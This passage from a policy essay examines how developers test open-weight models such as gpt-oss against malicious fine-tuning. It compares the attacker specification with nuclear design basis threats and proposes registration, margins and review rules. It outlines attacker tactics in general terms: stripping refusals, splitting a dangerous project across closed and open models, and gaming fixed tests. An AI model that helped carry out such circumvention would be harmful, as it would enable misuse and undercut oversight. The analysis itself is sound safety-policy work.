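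OpenAI also mentions that an attacker could combine gpt-oss with other models. The attacker could split a dangerous project into mostly harmless-looking questions, put those to a strong closed model, and put the openly harmful ones to a version of gpt-oss that never refuses. OpenAI used a refusal-free version of o3 as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from a closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting up a project this way. This comparison measures each model separately, but the two together might do better than either alone.

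### Time and the number of attempts

A laboratory can partly make up for a short schedule by running many jobs at once, but some work has to happen in sequence, such as commissioning a dataset from specialists, training on it, studying the mistakes and commissioning a better one. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, which is enough time for perhaps one such round.

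Some resources that attackers could use don't exist yet when the laboratory runs its test. OpenAI used o3 and a precursor of it for some of its training material, and later attackers will have stronger models for this. According to Zhang, four months after the gpt-oss release, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning benchmarks. An attacker could download such a model, remove its refusals and have it write training examples in private.

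An attacker who had the newer model would probably use it instead of gpt-oss. This is a fair reply, and it means errors in a bound tend to matter less as a model ages. But it doesn't apply to an attacker who can't afford to run the newer model, or who finds the older one easier to train.

Attackers also get more tries. Suppose a laboratory tests n recipes and outsiders eventually test m, and suppose all the scores come from the same distribution. The chance that the best recipe of all belongs to an outsider is then

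m ÷ (n + m)

If the laboratory tries five recipes and outsiders try 100, and each recipe is equally likely to be the best, the chance that the best one comes from an outsider is 100 ÷ 105, or about 95%. Assuming equal odds favors outsiders, whose recipes will usually be worse than OpenAI's, but 100 is a small number of tries for a model with millions of downloads.

How far outsiders might exceed the laboratory's score matters as much as how likely they are to exceed it. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 100 recipes will on average beat the best of five by about four points. If the outsiders' recipes are four points worse on average, the two best scores will be about equal. Under these assumptions, a strict upper bound is hard to defend, but a laboratory that adds a margin of five or ten points might be safe. The bell curve could be a poor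 assumption, however, because a discovery can raise scores by far more than ordinary variation would suggest.

gpt-oss had a margin like that in cybersecurity, where a four-point error would not have changed the conclusion. In biology, o3 was already close to High, so the same error could have mattered. Outsiders can't work out how close gpt-oss came to High without OpenAI's thresholds.

### Do low scores mean low danger?

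Wallace and colleagues argue that a high score on their cybersecurity tests wouldn't prove that a model had reached High capability, but a low score strongly suggests that it lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack by itself. An upper bound depends on the second inference. The argument works well for attacks that the model has to run alone, but less well for attacks by a skilled hacker who uses the model only for the tedious parts.

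The choice of baseline causes a similar problem in biology. OpenAI's threshold concerns how much a model helps novices, but the study compared gpt-oss with experts and other models. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model scored below the expert baseline of 54%. But a novice working alone might find almost none of the errors in the protocols, in which case the model could still be a great help. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to give novices the same tasks with and without the model. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that scores don't measure things like how often a model makes up facts.

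David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, raised a broader objection when he spoke to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. He said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous, but "they cannot show that it is safe." He didn't expect any amount of investment to change that in the foreseeable future. Krueger was talking about systems far more intelligent than people, but Zhang applies the remark to open-weight releases. The same reasoning holds there, because however many attacks have failed, the next one could succeed.

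A laboratory's failed attempts to fine-tune its own model into danger are evidence of safety, and they count for more when the attackers were skilled, varied and trying hard. But they support an estimate with a margin of error, not an upper bound. Engineers can conclude that a bridge is safe after loading it because they understand how loads cause failures and because the weather isn't aimed at the weakest joint. With model weights, nobody has a theory that predicts how much capability a given amount of fine-tuning will add, and attackers do look for the weakest point.

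Developers of closed models have the same trouble. Zhang quotes Anthropic as warning that clearly ruling out its next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" under current methods.

### The fallback: little added danger

If someone elicits more dangerous capability from gpt-oss than OpenAI did, the bound fails, but OpenAI can still argue that the release added little risk because other open models were already about as capable. Tse and colleagues make the general argument that an open model's marginal risk is minimal if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

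This argument can survive a weak test. What matters is how far an attacker could take the new model compared with the best rival, and for a given attacker

true gap = measured gap + what the laboratory missed in its own model − what it missed in the rival

OpenAI worked hard on malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss and did none on its rivals, so it probably underestimated the rivals' potential by more. Suppose gpt-oss scores two points above a rival in OpenAI's tests, but an attacker could add another five points to gpt-oss and another ten to the rival. The rival would then be three points ahead, and gpt-oss would add nothing to the best score an attacker can reach. If the attacker could instead add ten points to gpt-oss and five to the rival, gpt-oss would be seven points ahead. This could happen if gpt-oss was unusually easy to train, and Wallace and colleagues say their scores don't capture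 differences in how easily models can be fine-tuned.

The argument also depends on the choice of rival. Zhang notes that developers often struggle to agree on a shared baseline. An open rival is a reasonable baseline because an attacker can modify it in the same ways. A closed model is a harder one to use. Refusals, filters and account bans keep an attacker from using much of its capability, so an open release somewhat below the closed frontier could still give that attacker a lot. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models well below the closed frontier, which is a sensible way to save effort but could miss this kind of gain. Elsewhere they say that an open model can cross a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, which is in tension with recommending lighter checks.

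Baselines also change quickly. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis of gpt-oss, so its tests include neither. Leaving them out probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was.

The main reply is that small increases add up, as both Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues warn. Because nobody can recall open weights, the baseline never goes down. Each model that passes a marginal test also becomes part of the baseline for later models, including those from the same developer. Two companies could take turns justifying new releases by accurately citing each other's latest model.

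Defenders of the marginal argument have two answers. The first is that holding a model back achieves little, because somebody else will probably publish a similar one a few months later. That may be true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, their releases together produce the rise that none of them thinks it is causing.

The other answer is that a fixed level of capability becomes less dangerous as defences improve. Tse and colleagues cite companies that screen synthetic DNA orders and defenders who use open models to find and fix software flaws. If defences improve as fast as the models do, ten small steps need not add up to much. But Tse and colleagues treat whether defences will keep up as an open question, and a developer who relies on this answer should have some evidence that they are keeping up in its field.

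Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI gave marginal harm more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because a developer can do so little after releasing the weights. This is also a reason to worry more about absolute danger, since nobody can undo the total harm either.

The marginal argument is a decent reason to allow one release by one developer, but it works badly as a standing policy.

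### When the laboratory plays the attacker

The argument for in-house testing is that nobody else could do it as well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar argument when the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut, a company that guarded many of the plants, to supply mock attackers for security tests. The NRC said Wackenhut's familiarity with plant designs should make it a "more worthy and knowledgeable adversary force". The attackers also had to meet NRC standards for fitness, training and tactics.

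The Project on Government Oversight wrote to the NRC's chairman that this was a "blatant conflict of interest". It argued that nobody would trust the results whatever oversight the NRC provided. The dispute led to a special inquiry into whether the NRC staff had enough controls to keep the exercises valid and credible.

Both sides were partly right, because inside knowledge makes an attacker more able but doesn't make the attacker try harder. In a mock assault, observers can at least watch the attackers, and laser equipment records the hits. In a fine-tuning test, a half-hearted effort produces a low score, which the laboratory can then report honestly. Outsiders can check the measurement much more easily than the effort. SecureBio's tests put the fine-tuned gpt-oss at about the level of o3, which supports OpenAI's measurements, but SecureBio was testing the model that OpenAI had trained.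 If that training was weak, SecureBio's tests would have missed the same danger that OpenAI's did.

There is no sign that OpenAI held back. It published a list of ways its attack might have fallen short, and it built new training data in response to METR's advice. But a conflict of interest can weaken a test even when the testers act in good faith. A team with a release date has less reason to try another fine-tuning recipe after a reassuring score than after an alarming one.

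Poorly trained observers can also spoil a test that nobody is trying to rig. GAO found that the NRC relied on the plants to supply and train the controllers who followed each participant in the mock attacks. One plant used volunteer employees with no security background, and the NRC concluded that their level of training was partly why the exercises were inconclusive. In 2006 the NRC issued guidelines on what controllers should do and how plants should train them.

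GAO's two main criticisms of the design basis threat (DBT) were that the NRC's analysts took comments from the industry while they were still assessing the threat, and that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what they left out. The first problem is worse in OpenAI's process. The NRC was separate from the companies it regulated, and GAO still objected to the appearance of influence. OpenAI itself described the attacker, carried out the attack and wanted to publish the model. Its Safety Advisory Group provided some separation by reviewing the results, but that group is also part of OpenAI.

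The second problem is much the same in both cases. The NRC said that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' judgement, and OpenAI says that it decides through a holistic process. OpenAI told METR that it fixed its biology thresholds before the tests. If it did, that counts in its favour, because it couldn't quietly move them afterwards to suit the result. But it hasn't shown anyone outside the company what the thresholds were or how it recorded them.

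Advice from METR, an outside reviewer, made the attack stronger, but the review did little to question OpenAI's definition of the attacker. The reviewers worked from that definition, and METR says nobody asked it to consider an attacker with more resources. METR asked twice for clear criteria but was given no numbers.

GAO had more freedom than METR. It published its comparison of the NRC's drafts, which was its most damaging evidence, and moved the secret details to a classified report. METR had to cut its comparison of OpenAI's drafts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the change between those drafts was important, and a review that needs the company's approval can't settle that kind of doubt.

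The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism about the first problem. GAO later recorded that the NRC had separated its analysts from the industry's comments after the report. GAO had no power to order this, and the NRC had neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations at the time. A public account by a body with access to the drafts seems to have been enough to bring about the change.

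### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

A nuclear plant can improve its defences when the threat changes. After the NRC increased the size of the vehicle bomb in the DBT in 2003, plants built a second ring of barriers farther out and kept the first as another layer. This makes it tolerable for the NRC to base the DBT largely on past attacks and correct it later, as it did with vehicle bombs after 1993. If a laboratory finds after release that its attacker was too weak, it can change the specification for the next model, but it can't change the weights it has already released. The specification for open weights therefore has to allow for attackers who don't exist yet, and a method based on past attacks is badly suited to that.

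The two kinds of attacker also face different risks. A group that storms a power plant probably gets one try, and its members may die or go to prison if it fails. The NRC relied on such risks when it reasoned that a larger group would be more likely to get caught while preparing. Somebody who fine-tunes a model at home can fail 200 times without anyone knowing. That secrecy ends when the attacker attacks a live network or starts buying laboratory supplies, so the NRC's reasoning still partly applies to the later stages of an attack.

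The tests also lead to different decisions. The DBT requires the owner to be able to stop the attackers it describes, and if the guards fail an exercise, the owner has to fix the weakness, usually while the plant keeps running. A fine-tuning test informs a choice about whether to publish, and in OpenAI's case the company's own policy governed that choice. A fine-tuning test also has no guards to respond to the attack, so OpenAI's result depended on how good its staff's attack was, and a weak attack favoured release. A weak attack at a nuclear plant also makes the owner's security look better than it is, but the regulator can come back with a stronger one and order changes.

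When the NRC leaves an attacker out of the DBT, another body, such as the armed forces, the police or the aviation authorities, is responsible for dealing with that attacker. Critics doubted that those arrangements were good enough. When OpenAI left out the biology start-up in METR's example, no agency took over responsibility for it. Governments can still make the later steps of an attack harder, for instance by requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but they may not know which attackers the laboratory left out.

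All four differences make an error in the attacker specification more serious for open weights than for a nuclear plant, but a fifth makes it less serious. A nuclear plant contains the radioactive material, so attackers who beat the guards and destroy the right equipment can cause a disaster on the spot. Someone who gets more out of a model than the laboratory thought possible still needs the materials, equipment and practical skill to use what it provides. How much protection this gives depends on the field. In biology, the remaining steps are slow and physical, and suppliers or police may notice them. In cybersecurity, the model's output may itself be a weapon that the attacker can use within minutes.

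## Who should set the attacker specification, and when should it be revised?

Today, the developer of an open-weight model decides which attacker to test it against. The European Union and California require large developers to document their safety testing, but both appear to leave the choice of attacker to the company. In contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the design basis threat (DBT), which describes the attackers that nuclear plant owners must defend against.

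### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to fulfil them. The European Commission says that the Code is voluntary and that its safety chapter is relevant to only a few developers. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

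Developers who sign the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, better scaffolds and more computing power during the test. They must at least match what the "misuse actors" in their risk scenarios could do. But each developer writes its own scenarios and decides their number and detail. A developer whose scenario features a lone amateur has to match only what that amateur could do. The requirement for state-of-the-art methods gives some protection against careless testing, but it sets no budget, team size or deadline for the simulated attack.

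Outsiders can still use the requirement to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) assesses eight developers against it, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and notes details such as the reporting of pass@5 results. Those results show that a developer allowed repeated attempts, but whether five were enough depends on the attacker.

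In the Code, Samwald and colleagues give figures for an attacker who steals weights. Developers must protect unreleased weights from a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and substantial infrastructure of its own. This is almost the same as the third of RAND's five levels. The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, and the Code gives no figures for an attacker who can simply download them. One reason may be that RAND had already published a scale for thieves, while there was no accepted scale for people who fine-tune models.

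California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Enforcing a company's promises makes them more reliable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. For example, a framework that mentions "low-resource actors" is harder to violate than one that specifies an attacker with $1 million and three months.

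### Release zones and retesting

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts open-weight models into three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, admits only vetted users, or offers the model through its own servers while evaluating the weights |
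| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" for a particular danger | Suspends or postpones the release |

The same weights could be in the green zone if the strongest attacker has one server and public tools, and in the red zone if the attacker has a developer's resources. Tse and colleagues describe both kinds of attacker but leave the overall judgement to the developer. If a model turns out to be red after release, they can only recommend responses by others, since nobody can withdraw the weights.

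They also ask developers to retest the affected parts of a model after a material change to its training data, later training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or manner of release. These triggers mostly cover the developer's own changes. If someone else published a good dataset of expert-written biology problems, the attacker would become stronger even if the developer changed nothing. The European Code covers this case better because it requires an update when outside developments seriously undermine an earlier evaluation.

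The staged release of GLM-5.3 followed the yellow-zone pattern. Vetted partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI then offered it through its own servers before publishing the weights. This is Z.AI's own account. The company co-wrote the framework, which cites a statement Z.AI posted on X on 14 August 2026.

The value of the extra testing time depends on whether the partners could alter the weights and whether a bad result would have stopped publication. Tse and colleagues don't describe the attacker simulated for GLM-5.3 or give a score that would have stopped the release. Their account shows that Z.AI followed a careful sequence, but readers can't tell from it how demanding the tests were.

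### Separating threat analysis from the release decision

After the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the NRC, the agency gave its threat analysts more distance from the industry's comments. An AI company could do something similar by having one team describe the attacker and another decide whether to release the model.

According to Samwald and colleagues, a developer can satisfy part of the Code by making an executive responsible for monitoring risk, as long as that person doesn't also run research or product development. Few companies had such an executive when SaferAI reviewed the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score for having one was 0%, and only Anthropic described the role in detail. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

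The people who know best how to attack a model are often the ones who trained it, so analysts who never speak to them could specify an attack that makes no technical sense. The training team should therefore advise on what is possible, but shouldn't choose which attackers the test covers. A more serious objection to separating the teams is that both still answer to the same chief executive, who may want to release the model.

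A public body would be a better author for the basic specification because it has no product to launch, may see intelligence that a company can't, and could give every developer the same attacker. Each company could then add stronger attackers of its own. But the body would need people who follow the technology closely. In July 2025 the Code's chairs warned that the EU's AI Office lacked this capacity. They said scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" there, and asked for a foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 staff. Without such people, the specification could be out of date when it appears, and developers could justify using it because it was official.

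### Written reasons for leaving an attack out

GAO also wanted written criteria for excluding a capability from the DBT, which the NRC resisted as too restrictive.

Developers of open weights could use a short list of acceptable reasons, each with its own evidence:

| Reason for leaving out an attack | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|
| The specified attacker couldn't carry it out | An estimate of the money, skill and data needed |
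| The attacker would do as well starting from another model | A comparison in which both models receive the same fine-tuning |
| Someone else is responsible for stopping it | The name of that body, and its agreement |
| The laboratory couldn't test it | A larger safety margin |

The last row matters most in practice. OpenAI left some methods untried on gpt-oss, such as elaborate scaffolds, but an attacker might still be able to use them. Treating these gaps in the test as limits on the attacker would make the model look safer than anyone had shown it to be.

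The NRC's objection has some force. A rule that admits only attacks that have already happened would have kept vehicle bombs out of the DBT until 1993, and would exclude most attacks on new models. But criteria can be general enough to leave room for judgement, and GAO asked only for criteria of that kind. McCaslin and colleagues also usefully suggest that developers report any notable disagreements about how to interpret their results. One of the NRC's commissioners published a partial dissent in 2007 that showed outsiders where the arguments for the standard were weak, but a company's safety staff can rarely publish their dissents.

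### What to publish and what to keep confidential

The NRC publishes the kinds of attack that a nuclear plant must withstand but withholds the numbers. For fine-tuning tests, it would make more sense to publish the numbers, such as the attacker's budget, and withhold the training recipes, datasets and prompts that made the model most dangerous. Attackers who know how many people a plant is prepared to face can bring more. Knowing that a laboratory simulated an attacker with $1 million gives a real attacker little help, because that budget isn't a defense to overcome. The recipes, datasets and prompts would help much more.

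A developer can therefore publish the attacker's budget, team size, skills and time, and keep the successful methods confidential. But if the model becomes dangerous only after $3 million of training, a group with $3 million would learn from the published figure that the attempt is worthwhile. The developer could instead publish the specification of the attacker it tested and give the exact amount at which the model becomes dangerous only to a trusted reviewer.

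McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and that the public report include a statement from that party. Similarly, under the European Code, the AI Office receives the full report on a model, and the public may get a summary without sensitive safety or commercial information.

Confidentiality can also hide a weak attacker specification. The third party therefore needs permission to say publicly that a specification is inadequate, even if it can't explain every reason. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the gpt-oss review. By contrast, Samwald and colleagues want outside evaluators to control the publication of their findings. They would let developers delay publication of post-release evaluations by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases where publishing would materially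 increase the risk.

### Registering the attacker before the test

Zhang borrows from medical research the idea of fixing the attacker in advance, and adds a way to check that developers have done it. Each developer would describe its attackers in its safety framework, using all six attributes in Zhang's scheme. With every new model, it would explain how the tests reflected each attribute. An outside body would check both documents and file the attacker profiles in a public registry, with a timestamp showing they came before the results.

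METR makes a related argument about danger thresholds. Ideally, a developer would publish them and not change them for each new model. Because new tests keep appearing, METR also accepts regular updates, provided the developer shows the new thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI's internally registered biology thresholds don't meet that standard, because the company didn't share them with METR.

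Suppose a developer registers an attacker with a $1 million budget and a threshold of 60, and the model then scores 63. The developer can't then claim that it was only worried about attackers with $50,000. It can argue that the original attacker was unrealistic, but it has to do so openly.

The plan for a fine-tuning test should set a minimum amount of computing, number of recipes and amount of expert time, because the more likely fault is stopping too soon, once the score looks safe. Clinical trials need a strict plan that limits what researchers can try, since they may otherwise run one analysis after another until they find an effect. In a fine-tuning test, such a limit would make the test worse if it prevented testers from following up a surprising result. Testers could go beyond the minimum whenever they saw a promising attack, and would report everything they tried.

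Registration also doesn't make the attacker realistic, since a developer can register a weak attacker in advance and follow the plan perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they had registered the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but somebody still has to judge whether the attacker was strong enough.

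### How often to review the specification

Frequent reviews needn't lead to frequent changes: the NRC reviews the threat twice a year but has revised the DBT only three times.

Samwald and colleagues ask developers to reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think they are inadequate. Developers must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code's chairs suggested reviewing the Code itself regularly, such as every two years, and making emergency changes in very rare cases.

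Two years is too long to leave an attacker's budget unrevised. If a dollar buys 2.8 times as much each year, the middle rate in the illustration of falling costs, the same budget buys almost eight times as much after two years. The general rules could stay the same for two years, but the figures in the specification probably need checking at least once a year.

Zhang would audit developers whenever they change their attacker profiles or release a frontier model, rather than on a fixed schedule. Companies certified under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, follow such a schedule, with checks in the first two years and a full reassessment in the third. Zhang argues that audits triggered by changes and releases leave no gap in which practice can drift. But attackers may improve while the profiles stay the same. If a company did not change its profiles for three years,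 nothing would trigger a review of them, and each new model could pass an audit against an attacker from three years earlier.

A better system would set a fixed review date and name events that trigger an earlier review. These would include the publication of an important dataset, a much cheaper training method, an outsider beating the laboratory's score, and an attack or near miss involving any similar model. The Code already treats serious incidents and near misses as triggers.

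Reviews after incidents tend to concentrate on the last attack, as the NRC's did after the 1993 bombing. They also happen only if somebody notices the incident, so a year without known incidents is a poor reason to relax the specification.

Frequent reviews make planning difficult, which is why the NRC promised nuclear plants a period of stability in 2003. An AI developer also needs to know the specification before spending months on training and safeguards. Changes made after a fixed date could apply only to the next model, except in an emergency. That would be reasonable if the specification already made some allowance for future attackers.

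### Testing against a later attacker

Because a new specification can't protect weights that people have already downloaded, the test should simulate the attacker expected some years after release.

Take an attacker with $50,000, and look three years ahead. At the three illustrative growth rates, that budget would achieve as much as these amounts do today:

| Yearly growth in what a dollar achieves | Equivalent budget today |
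|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $169,000 |
| 2.8 times | $1.1 million |
| 4.5 times | $4.6 million |

A laboratory worried about a $50,000 attacker should then run a test costing about $1.1 million, or several million to allow for the fast case. The calculation covers only computing. For data, the laboratory could assume that some datasets that are now private will become public, and for skill, that AI agents will do much of the engineering.

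Three years is a guess. The period should last as long as the model remains attractive to attackers, which may be only a year or two if better open models appear every few months. But if developers start withholding their most capable models because of the danger, the last one they published could remain the best available for much longer. In that case, testers would have reason to look further ahead when testing the present model.

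The score can be wrong even if the laboratory chooses the right attacker, so the laboratory also needs a margin. Samwald and colleagues require one that accounts for later improvements in capability, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but they don't say how large it should be. Suppose a laboratory allows four points for recipes it didn't try, three for noise and five for better scaffolds. With a threshold of 60, the model would have to score below 48. The model in the first invented example scored 51 after $20,000 of training, so it would fail, although it passed without a margin. If the simulated attack already includes future computing, the margin shouldn't include it again.

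Adding the three allowances together is cautious because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. A developer could replace these guesses with evidence by recording how far outsiders later exceeded its scores on earlier models. A 12-point margin is excessive if outsiders usually exceeded its scores by two points, but too small if they once exceeded them by 15.

### Who deals with stronger attackers?

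Some attackers will be stronger than the specification, however far ahead the laboratory plans. The government is mainly responsible for defending nuclear plants against such attackers, but Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications of open weights as unresolved.

Under European rules, as Tse and colleagues summarise them, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The biology start-up in METR's example could therefore take on a developer's duties when it published its retrained weights. This would work for an honest company that regulators can find, but not for a criminal group or an anonymous account.

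For each attacker a developer leaves out of the specification, it could name the body best placed to act, such as a cybersecurity agency, a health authority or a hosting site. It should also tell that body before the release and get its agreement, because mentioning a government agency in a report doesn't give it new duties. If no body accepts responsibility, the developer should say so and treat the gap as a reason to run its own tests against that attacker or delay the release. A staged release could give these bodies time to prepare.

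### The case against a common standard

Some developers have good reasons to worry about different attackers. A model that is excellent at hacking but poor at biology calls for a different test from one with the opposite strengths. Zhang argues that developers can share a way of describing attackers without agreeing on which ones matter. Without a shared description, two laboratories can seem to measure the same risk when they have assumed different attackers. Zhang compares this with ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Six agencies chose different things to measure, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

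The comparison gives a stronger case for adopting a common vocabulary than for adopting a common attacker. A regulator that wants a single pass mark needs more agreement than Zhang's scheme provides. The regulator could set a minimum attacker for each field and let developers explain any additions.

Smaller developers have a stronger complaint, because a test with $1.1 million of computing is a modest expense for OpenAI but could cost a small laboratory more than its model did. Samwald and colleagues let smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. They also reduce the work for a model that does no better than an approved "safe reference model" on light benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. This saves a lot of repeated testing, but two models with equal scores on those benchmarks may still respond differently to fine-tuning.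 A public institute could run the expensive attack for small developers, which would also make the tester more independent.

A fixed attacker also lets developers prepare for that attacker and nothing stronger, like the guards who left their posts after counting the DBT's maximum number of attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests for its diesel cars. Testers can make it harder to prepare a model for the test alone by keeping some recipes secret, changing them between releases and adding one attack beyond the specification. But a developer who doesn't know the exact test can't be sure of passing, which again makes it hard to plan.

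A strict European standard would also give Europeans limited protection if developers elsewhere published similar models without testing them, because people can download weights from anywhere. It might even encourage developers to release from countries with weaker rules. SaferAI found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together. A minimum attacker that many countries accepted would help, but it would probably be weaker than the one the most cautious country wanted.

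The last objection is that a cautious standard would block useful models. Tse and colleagues list many benefits of open weights. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, and other laboratories can repeat published experiments. Organisations can run a model without sending private data to another company. People can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect, and security teams can use it to find flaws in their own systems. Planning for attackers further in the future, or adding a larger safety margin, raises the chance of withholding a model that no attacker could have made dangerous.

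Limiting the standard to models near the frontier, as Tse and colleagues do in their framework, would largely avoid this drawback. For models the standard still covers, the developer can offer some of the benefits through vetted access while it gathers more evidence. That works reasonably well for a university with a formal agreement, but much less well for someone who needs to run the model offline or would never have been on the developer's list of approved users.
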